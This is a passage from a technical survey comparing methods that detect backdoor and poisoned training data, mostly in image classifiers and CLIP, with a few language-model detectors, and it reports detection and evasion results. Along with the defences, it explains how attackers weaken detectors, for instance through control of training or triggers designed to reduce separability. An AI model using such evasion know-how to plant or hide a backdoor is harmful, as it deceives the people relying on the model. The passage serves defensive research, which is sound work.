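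Beatrix assumes that a trigger pushes some of these entries outside the range found in clean images. If the trigger does not, Beatrix still flags some clean samples, because its threshold is a percentile of clean scores. It then flags a similar share of samples in every class. An attack on every class can produce the same pattern, since it leaves no clean classes for comparison.

An attacker who controls training can also weaken the signal. On CIFAR-10, one such attack reduced the detection rate to 51.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the model kept 89.8% accuracy and the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time. A stronger version reduced the detection rate to 14.0%, but also lowered accuracy to 69.5%. An attacker who can only alter the data does not have this much control.

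### Deep k-nearest neighbours: asking the neighbours to vote

In targeted clean-label poisoning, an attacker might want a model to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The poisoned images look like frogs and are labelled "frog", but their representations lie near the aeroplane's. Training on them moves the boundary between the classes so that the aeroplane falls on the frog side.

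*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the labels of nearby samples to find clean-label poison. For each training sample, the method finds the k nearest samples of any class, measuring distance in the last hidden layer. It removes the sample unless its label is the most common one among those neighbours. For example, it removes a poisoned image labelled "frog" if its neighbours are mostly labelled "aeroplane".

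If k, the number of nearest neighbours checked, is small, poisoned frog images in a tight cluster may escape detection because their neighbours are mostly other poisoned frogs. When k is more than twice the number of poisoned samples, they cannot form a majority of the neighbours. In tests with five poisoned images, detection approached its best level at k = 10.

A defender does not know how many poisoned samples there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of samples per class. With a larger k, a clean image's neighbourhood may include so many samples from another class that the image's own label is no longer the most common. Test accuracy declined slightly when k exceeded twice the class size, and sharply beyond four times.

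They tested two attacks on CIFAR-10, setting k to the class size in both. One attack placed 50 poisoned images close to the target in each attempt. Over 16 attempts, the vote removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. The other surrounded the target with five poisoned images in a fine-tuning set of 500. Over 102 attempts, the vote removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. Neither attack succeeded after filtering.

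Removing the images furthest from their class average caught 395 of 800 poisoned images in the first test and 509 of 510 in the second, where it also removed 9.1% of the clean images. The neighbours' labels therefore helped most when the poisoned images were not unusually far from their class average.

In both tests, the network supplying the representations had first been trained on clean data. This differs from the usual advice to train the detection model on the suspect data, and it probably matters because training on the poisoned frogs would tend to move them towards the other frogs, where their label would win the neighbours' vote. An independent encoder should also help against ordinary backdoors, because a backdoored model may group all the stickered stop signs together, so that their nearest neighbours share the same wrong label.

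The vote assumes that the target's true class has enough samples near the poison. Detection got worse when that class had less than 70% as many images as the others. Peri and colleagues corrected this by duplicating images in the smaller class until the classes were equal in size, which brought the defence's success rate close to 100%. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that poison usually passes the vote when it outnumbers the target's true class. The defence is also weaker when the target belongs to no class in the training set, because no cluster of correctly labelled samples surrounds the poison.

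The method can also fail by discarding increasing amounts of clean data. Stopping the attack in *Bullseye Polytope* completely required a k above 150, and the vote then discarded more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean. Comparing every pair of samples takes little computation for small datasets, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, reaching about 1.25 billion for 50,000 images. The method is still used as a baseline for attacks without triggers, including in *SAGE* (2026), which sets k to the class size.

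### Local density: detection without class labels

CLIP models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network turns each picture into a vector and another does the same for each caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The data have no class labels, so a defender can't sort the samples by class or take a vote among the labels of neighbouring samples.

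Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, instead measure how crowded the space around each picture is. They train CLIP on the suspect data, then split the data into random batches of 2,048 picture-caption pairs. For each picture q, they compute k-dist(q), the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pictures and the captions in the batch, which is larger when the neighbourhood is sparser. They use k = 16.

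Clean pictures of unusual subjects can also have sparse neighbourhoods. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares a picture with its own neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o),

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o. A related score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to a power that estimates how many directions the data vary in around o. If q's distance is 0.9 and each neighbour's is 0.6, SLOF is 1.5. With four local dimensions, DAO is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

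Poisoned images stand out because the trigger places them close together and far from the clean ones, and because few of them appear in the same batch. When 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's sixteenth nearest neighbour in the batch is almost certainly clean and far away.

The table shows AUROC for a small patch trigger at different poison rates. It includes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

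| Poison rate, whole set | k | k-dist | SLOF | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, a batch has about 20 poisoned pictures, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture could also be poisoned. Detection was still perfect, so the scarcity of poisoned pictures can't fully explain why SLOF works. Poisoned pictures may also lie further from one another than clean ones do. At 10%, a batch has about 205 poisoned pictures, and SLOF worked only after Huang and colleagues increased k, the number of neighbours, above 205.

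The LID column shows a more dangerous failure. An AUROC near 0 means the score ranks almost every poisoned picture below the clean ones. A defender who removed the highest-scoring pictures would keep nearly all the poisoned ones.

Results also depend on the trigger and the network. With a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, SLOF had an AUROC of at least 0.987 for every attack except a clean-label one (0.971). With a vision transformer, the AUROC fell to 0.884 for a blended trigger and 0.715 for the clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the defender can train a ResNet-50 for detection and then train any other network.

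Even a detector with an excellent AUROC raises many false alarms when poison is this rare. The copy of CC3M, a public dataset of web pictures and captions, had 2.3 million pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned pictures. At the threshold that catches 95% of them, SLOF wrongly flagged 0.25% of the clean pictures, which is roughly 26 for each poisoned picture caught.

Removing so many clean images may do little harm. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained, accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Attack success fell to 0.6% or less for seven of nine attacks, but was still 9.6% for a photo-filter trigger and 15.0% for an attack with three triggers and several targets.

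Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about one GPU-hour. Training the CLIP model that supplies the representations takes about 100 GPU-hours, so detection requires little extra computation mainly when someone already plans to train such a model.

The method also found odd samples in the original CC3M, to which the team had added no poison. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the old captions. Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake, which appeared 798 times with the same caption, or in about 0.03% of the dataset.

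Huang and colleagues suspected that these pictures had created an accidental backdoor. They started from one of the cakes and searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match other pictures to the cake caption. On their own model, the pattern they found worked for 92.4% of ImageNet test pictures. A similar search produced a pattern that worked 98.9% of the time on a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset.

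As a check, they searched for patterns that would make pictures match a caption about a great white shark. These patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The difference supports the idea of an accidental backdoor, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the shark searches started from random values instead of a real picture. A sparse neighbourhood shows only that a sample is unusual, so someone still has to look at it to judge whether it is an attack, a broken link or a picture of a cake.

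### Influence: how a sample would change the model

Two samples can have similar representations and still affect training differently. An influence function estimates how the model's parameters would change if one training sample counted slightly more. In the form given by *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), it is

I(x) = −H⁻¹∇L(x),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on sample x, the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. The Hessian H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Multiplying I(x) by the gradient of the loss on another sample estimates how x affects the model's performance on that sample.

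Calculating influence exactly is impractical for most networks. For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian H has 10¹⁴ entries, so defenders approximate it or leave it out and compare gradients directly. The results can also be inaccurate, because the formula suits simple models better than deep networks.

Influence scores can be used to trace a misclassified input back to the training samples responsible. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) tested this with planted poison, averaging over 20 models. Every score identified the poison on MNIST, but only three did on a harder dataset, CoMNIST. *Delta-Influence* (2024) likewise found that standard influence functions, applied directly, did not accurately identify poison in deep networks. Tracing also requires an input on which the attack has already worked, and a defender checking a new dataset does not have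 one.

Other methods compare the training samples with one another. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) assumes that poisoned samples affect each other more than clean ones do, because the model learns the same rule from all of them. It links every pair of samples by their mutual influence and extracts the group with the highest average influence. As in a full neighbour search, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

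*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies existing detectors to influence vectors instead of representations. Across eight attacks, the silhouette score was on average 122% higher for influence vectors. Average attack success over three datasets was 3.8% after filtering by influence, compared with 47.2% after filtering by representation. These results are compatible with the doubts about the accuracy of influence estimates, because a detector only needs the estimates to differ between clean and poisoned samples, even if they poorly predict the effect of removing a sample.

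A gradient with respect to activations does not require the Hessian. For each channel in a layer, Yuan and colleagues compute how the model's score for a sample's given label would change if that channel became slightly more active. Their method, AGPD, compares the direction of the vector of these values with that of a clean reference image of the same class. A poisoned and a clean image may have similar activations, but the network may depend on different channels to assign the label.

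At the last hidden layer, this gradient equals the final layer's weights for the class, so it is identical for every sample with that label. Samples with the same label can therefore differ only in their gradients at earlier layers. AGPD searches the convolutional layers for the one where some class has an unusually wide spread of gradient directions. It then removes samples from that class whose gradients point far from the reference, repeating until the remaining distribution settles.

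In four attacks for which both figures are available, the silhouette score was 0.47 to 0.53 for activations and 0.61 to 0.70 for gradients. The activations already separated fairly well in these cases, so detection rates on harder attacks are better evidence. The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | AGPD | SCAn | Beatrix | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 90.1% | 96.0% | 87.2% | 16.8% |
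| Warping | 97.8% | 87.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Blended, designed to reduce separation | 89.3% | 99.2% | 4.6% | 24.3% |
| Clean-label, sample-specific | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed patch, every class a target | 97.3% | 0% | 40.3% | 0% |

AGPD's false positive rate was at most 0.33% in these tests. The clean-label attack gives the clearest sign that gradients can separate poisoned samples from clean ones when activations do not, since all three activation-based detectors in the table failed on it. The blended attack is weaker evidence for this, because SCAn caught more of the poisoned samples than AGPD did.

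These attacks were large, with poison making up 10% of the whole training set, or 5% for clean-label attacks. When there was one target class, about half of that class was poison, which alone could defeat spectral signatures. When poison made up only 0.5% of the whole set, AGPD still caught around 90% of it in most attacks, while SCAn caught almost none.

AGPD needs at least one trusted image per class, and the main tests used ten. It must also compute gradients for every sample and examine many layers, which may take a lot of computation for large models. If clean and poisoned samples depend on the same channels, no class has an unusual spread and the method removes nothing. No class stands out when every class is a target either, so Yuan and colleagues added a fixed limit on the spread. They set this limit at 0.3 on CIFAR-10, but other data may need a different one.

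Some detectors for language models also use gradients. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025) uses EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with smaller pieces, and reports that removing the detected poison restored performance in two models, the larger with 1.3 billion parameters. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each sample's gradient spreads over different directions, assuming that the gradients of poisoned samples spread more evenly. It caught every poisoned sample in three question-answering datasets, even when the attacker knew the method, but in one of those datasets more than 40% of the samples it flagged were clean.

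Khaddaj and colleagues use influence to look for features instead of individual samples. For each example, they fit a "datamodel", a simple function that predicts the model's output on that example based on which samples were in the training set. They use the weights of these functions to estimate how strongly every possible feature affects the model, without specifying the features in advance. They treat the strongest feature as the backdoor and look for the samples that contain it. This works without latent separability, but the datamodels must predict accurately, and fitting them requires training many models on random subsets of the data. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method will remove the clean samples that contain that feature and leave the poisoned ones in place.

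## Using the model's outputs: loss, confidence and consistency

A backdoor also affects a model's outputs. The model often learns poisoned samples sooner than clean ones, and its predictions for them change less when the input or the network is perturbed. A defender can measure both effects from losses, predicted labels or probabilities, sometimes without access to the hidden layers.

### Anti-backdoor learning: low loss early in training

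The training loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the sample's label, so it falls towards zero as the model learns the sample. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. In every case, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, apparently because linking a trigger to a label is easier than learning to tell the classes apart. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

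Picking the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs still works badly. Some poisoned images have a high loss even when the average loss on poisoned images is low, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) therefore keeps the loss on clean images from falling too far.

1. Train for 20 epochs on the loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. Above γ this is normal training. Below γ the sign flips, and each update pushes the loss back up.
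2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally for 60 epochs, then spend 20 more raising the loss on the isolated samples while lowering it on the rest.

A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean images stays around that level, while the model learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss falls below it. With a fixed patch as the trigger, poisoned images made up 100% of the CIFAR-10 images the team isolated using the sign change, but only 26% of those it isolated without it.

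Isolation alone does not clean the dataset. If 5,000 images are poisoned, the isolated 1% contains at most 500 of them, and a model retrained without those 500 still had an attack success rate of 100%. The unlearning in the last step lowered the rate to 3.0%. Over ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The method did worst against a composite attack, whose trigger is a mix of ordinary image features (29.8%), a sample-specific attack (18.5%) and a blended one (16.2%).

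The assumption that the model learns poison first fails for some attacks. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used ABL's loss to detect poison in CIFAR-10. It caught 85.4% of fixed-patch poison and 28.1% of warped images, but none of the poison from Narcissus. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose optimised trigger is about as hard to learn as the target class's own features. ABL also fails when an attack makes the link between trigger and label more complex. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), three such attacks, all designed to weaken latent separability, still succeeded at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 after ABL.

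The label-smoothing method of Peng and colleagues assumes the opposite, that the model learns falsely labelled poison slowly. Both assumptions may be right at different poison rates. Li and colleagues mostly poisoned 10% of the whole set and found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster as the rate rose, whereas Peng and colleagues' hardest tests used 0.3%. A defender who does not know the rate therefore cannot be sure which end of the loss ranking to inspect. In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tested a later refinement of ABL against the same three attacks at 0.3%, and its AUROC was close to or below 0.5.

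### STRIP: overlaying other images

Other detectors wait until the model has finished training, then disturb the input and watch the prediction. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the suspect image with N clean images, one at a time, and run each blend through the model. A trigger that works on any picture should still work when another picture shows through it. The score is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions:

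H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the n-th blend. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose a model classifies signs as stop, speed limit or yield. For a stop sign with a sticker, the model outputs the probabilities (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) on each of two blends. Each has an entropy of about 0.16, so their average, H, is also 0.16. For a clean stop sign, the model outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on one blend and (0.6, 0.4, 0) on the other. The entropies are 1.49 and 0.97, so H is 1.23.

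The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, not whether the blends get the same label. If the model labeled one blend a stop sign and the next a yield sign, both with high confidence, H would be as low as it is for the sticker. STRIP works because blending two clean pictures usually produces an uncertain prediction.

To set the threshold, the defender computes the entropy H for clean images, assumes the values are normally distributed and chooses an acceptable false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which gave a threshold of 0.28. Very low rates can be impossible to achieve. On MNIST, a rate of 0.05% would have required a negative threshold, and entropy is never negative.

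At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% of the images with one of two triggers. Most tests used 100 blends, but ten were enough on traffic signs. Running ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for the prediction itself.

Source-specific triggers weaken STRIP, because blending in another picture can hide the source class that the trigger depends on. Gao and colleagues found that the scores of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender without triggered examples could not tell where to put the threshold. STRIP does worse against warping, catching about 5% or less of warped training images in three separate comparisons on CIFAR-10, probably because blending destroys the slight bends that form the trigger.

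### SCALE-UP: multiplying pixel values

STRIP needs the model's probabilities, which an online service may not reveal. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values in an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of factors),

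where C(x) is the label that the model predicts for x. The method flags an image if the score is above a threshold that the defender chooses. If four of the five copies keep their label, the score is 0.8. With five copies only six scores are possible, so the defender cannot adjust the threshold finely.

Brightening clean images changes the model's predictions less for some classes than for others. A defender who has clean images (the tests used 100 per class) can correct for this with the mean and standard deviation of their scores in the predicted class. This raised the average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933.

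| Attack on CIFAR-10 | STRIP, AUROC | SCALE-UP without clean data, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Warping | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 |

Screening slowed predictions by only about 5%, because the copies can go through the model in one batch. Guo and colleagues prove that scaled triggered images keep the target label, but only for a simplified model and as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, which is far from a realistic attack. An attacker who controls training can make the model change its label when triggered images are brightened. This lowered the AUROC to 0.467, but it made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise disabled it.

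### PSBD: switching off parts of the network

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally during training to prevent overfitting. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply it after training, to disturb the model instead of the image. On CIFAR-10 with a suitable dropout rate, the model's prediction changed for about 80% of clean images and almost none of the poisoned ones. The changed predictions for clean images were nearly always the attacker's target class. Their explanation is that many units become biased towards the target class during training, and that this bias determines the prediction once dropout has removed the finer features of a clean image. This explanation is incomplete, because on a larger dataset, Tiny ImageNet, most clean images moved to some other class.

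The score is the average loss of confidence in the original prediction c over k runs with dropout:

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ P_c(x; dropout run i).

In the experiment on changing predictions, k was 3. An image's score is its average drop in confidence, and a low score is suspicious. For example, a clean image whose confidence drops from 0.95 to an average of 0.10 scores 0.85, while a poisoned image that goes from 0.99 to 0.97 scores 0.02.

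PSBD uses unlabelled clean images, equal in number to 5% of the training set, to set both the dropout rate and the threshold. The defender looks for a dropout rate at which predictions change for about 80% of the clean images and for as small a share of the training images as possible. Poisoned images cause the gap between these shares. If none of their predictions change, 10% poison produces a gap of about eight percentage points, but 0.3% produces only a quarter of a point, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. The lowest poison rate in the main comparison was 1%.

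The threshold is the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores, so the defender accepts losing up to about a quarter of the clean training data. The actual share lost on CIFAR-10 was lower, averaging 13.6%, possibly because a model starts out more confident on images it was trained on, so its confidence can fall further.

Li and colleagues compared detectors on seven attacks, most of which poisoned 10% of the whole training set. The table gives the average detection rate, followed by the false positive rate.

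| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 99.4% / 13.6% | 95.5% / 19.2% | 92.9% / 12.1% |
| STRIP | 68.9% / 10.7% | 61.4% / 9.9% | 53.8% / 9.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 89.9% / 24.4% | 45.4% / 33.8% | 72.2% / 25.1% |
| SPECTRE | 92.3% / 40.6% | 55.6% / 48.1% | 53.6% / 49.7% |
| SCAn | 83.2% / 1.3% | did not finish | did not finish |

PSBD was the only method with a high detection rate on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, though, SCAn detected at least 89% of the poison in six of the seven attacks while discarding far fewer clean images. Its average is low because it detected none of the poison in the seventh, a blended attack designed to reduce latent separability. PSBD detected 98.2% of that poison.

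### Confusion training: making clean samples hard to learn

The detectors above look for traces of an attack after the model has learned the backdoor. Qi and colleagues argue that this fails to use the defender's main advantage, control over training. Their method, confusion training, deliberately impairs the model's ability to recognise clean images while leaving the backdoor intact.

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way.
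2. Continue training on pairs of batches, one from the suspect data and one from a clean reference set with random wrong labels. The loss is [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabelled clean batch)] / λ, with λ large enough for the second term to dominate.
3. Discard the suspect samples with the highest loss and repeat the previous step on the remainder, in which the share of poison is now higher.
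4. Flag the samples whose given label the model still predicts, looking only in classes that a test similar to SCAn's marks as possible targets.

The wrong labels teach the model that a stop sign's shape and colour don't predict its label. None of the clean images carry the trigger sticker, so the wrong labels don't weaken the link between the sticker and "speed limit". After training, the model gets most clean images wrong but predicts the attacker's label, "speed limit", for most poisoned ones.

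The method draws new wrong labels at every step, because the model could otherwise memorise them. With ten classes, a model that guessed at random would match 10% of the clean labels, and each match in a target class would be a false positive. Training only on wrong labels pushes the share of matches below 10%.

The clean set usually held 2,000 images, which don't need labels because the model from the first step can label them. When Qi and colleagues used only 250 clean images, the false positive rate rose to between 2% and 21%, depending on the attack, but models trained on the remaining data still reached about 92% accuracy.

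With the full clean set, confusion training caught at least 96.0% of the poison in eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. The attacks included the three that weaken latent separability. On traffic signs, it caught between 94.2% and 98.5% of the poison from those three, while SPECTRE caught none of it.

A separate test was less favourable. At a poison rate of 0.3% of the whole set, Guo and colleagues found that confusion training detected the source-specific attack perfectly, but caught only 78.6% of the poison from the blended attack while flagging 58.9% of the clean images. On the third, a patch attack, it caught 66.0% of the poison and flagged 28.1% of the clean images. These results used the best threshold for each attack, which a real defender could not have known. Guo and colleagues were presenting a rival method, but that may matter less than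 their use of a different network, EfficientNetV2. Qi and colleagues had found the method stable on two types of network and erratic on two others, and they recommend networks that are easy to train.

### ASSET: pulling the two groups apart

Confusion training needs labelled training data, and it fails against Narcissus, whose trigger is entangled with genuine features of the target class. Pan and colleagues designed ASSET to handle both unlabelled data and triggers of this kind. It lowers a loss on clean reference images and raises it on the suspect data. The two effects roughly cancel for clean samples in the suspect data, but poisoned samples are affected mainly by the increase, so their loss ends up high.

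The loss on the clean images is the variance of the model's raw class scores f₁ to f_k before it turns them into probabilities:

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²,

where f̄ is their average. Lowering this loss makes the scores flat, so that the model favours no class. It requires no labels. If the suspect data have labels, ASSET raises the ordinary training loss on them instead, because this works faster.

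On its own, this procedure fails when poison is rare, because a few poisoned samples hardly affect the average over a batch. It also fails when the model learns the backdoor slowly, since long training lets the model memorise which images belong to which set. ASSET therefore adds an inner step:

1. Take a training step that lowers the loss on a batch of clean reference images.
2. Take a batch of suspect data and run both batches through an ordinary model trained on the suspect data. Train a small two-layer network to tell the two batches apart from that model's outputs.
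3. Keep only the suspect samples that the small network separates most confidently. These should be mostly poison.
4. Take a training step that raises the loss on those samples alone, then return to the first step.

After the last round, ASSET computes every training sample's loss. It fits a bell curve to the lower half of the losses, on the assumption that less than half of the data is poisoned, and flags the samples whose losses are extremely unlikely under that curve.

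The tests used 1,000 unlabelled clean images. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 95.8% of the poisoned images on average and at least 90.7% for each attack, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean images. Confusion training caught 83.5% of the poisoned images on average. The difference comes from the Narcissus attack, which poisoned only 25 of the 50,000 images. ASSET caught 23 of them and wrongly flagged about 170 clean images, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. None of the seven other detectors caught more than three of the poisoned images.

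ASSET also worked better when half of the training set was poisoned with a fixed patch. It left four of the 25,000 poisoned images in the set, while confusion training left all of them. However, the main comparison did not include the three attacks that weaken latent separability, so it does not show which method works better against them.

### Self-supervised and transfer learning

In self-supervised learning, a model first trains on unlabelled images, for instance by learning to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same picture. Then only its last layer is trained, on a small labelled set. An attacker can poison the unlabelled images, and confusion training cannot detect this because those images have no labels to compare with predictions.

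Pan and colleagues tried three such attacks on CIFAR-10. ASSET detected 91.5%, 96.0% and 97.4% of the poison. Beatrix, the best of the other detectors on average, detected under 3% in the first two attacks and 73.4% in the third. The first two attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, so the model may have had little backdoor for a conventional detector to find. This makes the low scores less alarming, but an attack that fails with one training method could succeed with another.

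Transfer learning fine-tunes a model already trained on other data, updating either all its layers or only the last. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 with models pretrained on ImageNet. The percentages in the first column are shares of the fine-tuning set.

| Layers trained and attack | ASSET | Confusion training | STRIP | ABL's loss | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, fixed patch (20%) | 98.7% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 85.1% |
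| All, clean-label (5%) | 95.2% | 78.0% | 25.6% | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Last, blended (20%) | 99.2% | 0% | 67.1% | 49.3% | 68.5% |
| Last, clean-label (5%) | 95.6% | 82.4% | 35.6% | 61.2% | 74.4% |

Plots of the representations showed more overlap between clean and poisoned images after fine-tuning a pretrained model than after training from scratch. A pretrained model already has good features for both kinds of image, so fine-tuning does less to push them apart. This explains why the representation-based detectors had trouble. Output-based detectors did no better as a group, so the choice between outputs and representations matters less here than whether the defender actively separates the samples.

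### How far the published comparisons agree

All of these results come from teams comparing their own methods with rival ones, and the same rival's results can vary widely between comparisons. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 from three of these comparisons.

| Detector and attack | Li and colleagues (PSBD) | Pan and colleagues (ASSET) | Qi and colleagues (confusion training) |
|---|---|---|---|
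| STRIP, fixed patch | 100% | 25.4% | 100% |
| STRIP, blended | 99.3% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| STRIP, warping | 5.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Spectral signatures, fixed patch | 38.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| SPECTRE, warping | 95.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% |

Differences in poison rate explain some of this. The PSBD tests poisoned 10% of the whole set, the ASSET tests used rates of 5% or 10% for these attacks, and Qi and colleagues chose the lowest rate at which each attack still worked well. Lower rates give weaker backdoors, which could explain why STRIP no longer detected the blended trigger. But they cannot explain why it caught a quarter of the fixed-patch poison at 5% and all of it at both higher and lower rates, so the implementations or thresholds must also differ.

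Some of the baseline scores are almost uninformative. In the PSBD comparison on traffic signs, the spectral signatures method has a detection rate of 47.6% and a false positive rate of 50.2% for six of the seven attacks. Identical figures for such different attacks suggest that the program discarded about half of the data each time. When 10% of the whole set is poisoned, the number of samples the method is supposed to remove from each class is larger than most of the classes. STRIP's failure on warped images is more believable because all three teams found it.

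### Choosing between outputs and representations

The output-based methods differ a good deal in the access and computing time they require.

| Detector | Access | Clean images in the main tests | Extra computation | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Control of training | None | Isolation adds under 10% to a CIFAR-10 training run | Training a clean model on poisoned data |
| STRIP | Probabilities | A held-out set to blend in | 10 to 100 predictions per input | Screening inputs |
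| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or 100 per class | Five predictions per input | Screening inputs |
| PSBD | The model itself, to add dropout | 5% of the training set's size | A few predictions per sample at each dropout rate tried | Cleaning training data |
| Confusion training | Control of training | 2,000 | Several further rounds of training | Cleaning training data |
| ASSET | Control of training | 1,000 | A second model, plus a small network for each batch | Cleaning training data |

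For a defender who has trained a model on the suspect data, representations are usually the easier signal to use, because scoring them takes little extra work. Confusion training and ASSET take more work, but they are worth trying when the easier methods find nothing and the source of the data is doubtful.

According to Wu and colleagues, a defender screening inputs to a deployed model controls only those inputs and may or may not have access to the model. Beatrix is fast but needs the hidden activations, which a customer of an online service cannot see. STRIP works if the service returns probabilities, and SCALE-UP works even if it returns only labels. ABL's isolation step and confusion training cannot screen these inputs, because both need a given label to compare with the model's output.

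False positives also do more harm when screening inputs to a deployed model than when filtering training data. A defender who loses 10% of the clean training images can often still train a good model, but a screen with the same false positive rate rejects one in ten legitimate inputs. In the three comparisons, the thresholds used for STRIP flagged about a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 images in most tests, which would be too many for a car that has to read every road sign.

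## Setting the threshold and checking the cleaned model

A detector's scores rank the samples, but the defender still has to decide how many to remove. Published tests often make this easier than it is in practice, because the researchers know how many samples they poisoned and sometimes give the detector that number.

### Removal budgets

A removal budget is a fixed number of samples to discard. For spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, with an assumed poison rate of 5% of the target class, the budget is 375 images per class, or 3,750 in all.

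The assumed rate can be wrong in either direction. If the attacker poisoned 50 images, the defender discards at least 3,700 clean ones. If the attacker poisoned 500, removing 375 images from the target class leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. In the SPECTRE experiments, a single-pixel backdoor with 125 poisoned images succeeded 63% of the time.

The budget also depends on what the rate is a percentage of. If the defender takes it to mean 5% of the whole set, there could be 2,500 poisoned images, all in one class. The budget is then 3,750 images per class, or three-quarters of the data.

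A similar problem arises in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tests detectors on networks that process brief pulses instead of continuous values. The attack poisoned 592 samples, 10% of the target class. The detectors received all 592 but only 3,000 clean samples, which raised the poisoned share to 16.5%. The experiment based the removal budget on this higher rate. A budget based on the original 10% would have been about 539 samples, too few to remove all 592 poisoned ones even with a perfect ranking.

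### Thresholds that adapt to the data

A fixed cut-off on the score doesn't require choosing in advance how many samples to remove, but the scores of clean and poisoned samples usually overlap, as the losses did in tests of anti-backdoor learning. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) therefore splits the data in stages. It first retrains the model on the half with the lowest loss, which contains a higher proportion of poisoned samples. Repeating this process produces a model that has learned the backdoor well enough to help identify the remaining poisoned samples.

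With a clean reference set, a defender can instead set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of same-label reference representations that is closest to the image's own representation, and subtracts it. The remainder should contain little of the ordinary variation within the class. *SCR* then looks for a direction in which many of a class's remainders shift together, and scores each image by how far it lies in that direction.

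To set the threshold, they score the reference images in the same way, leaving each one out of its own average. If the m reference scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ̂, the threshold is

τ = s̄ + t · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/m),

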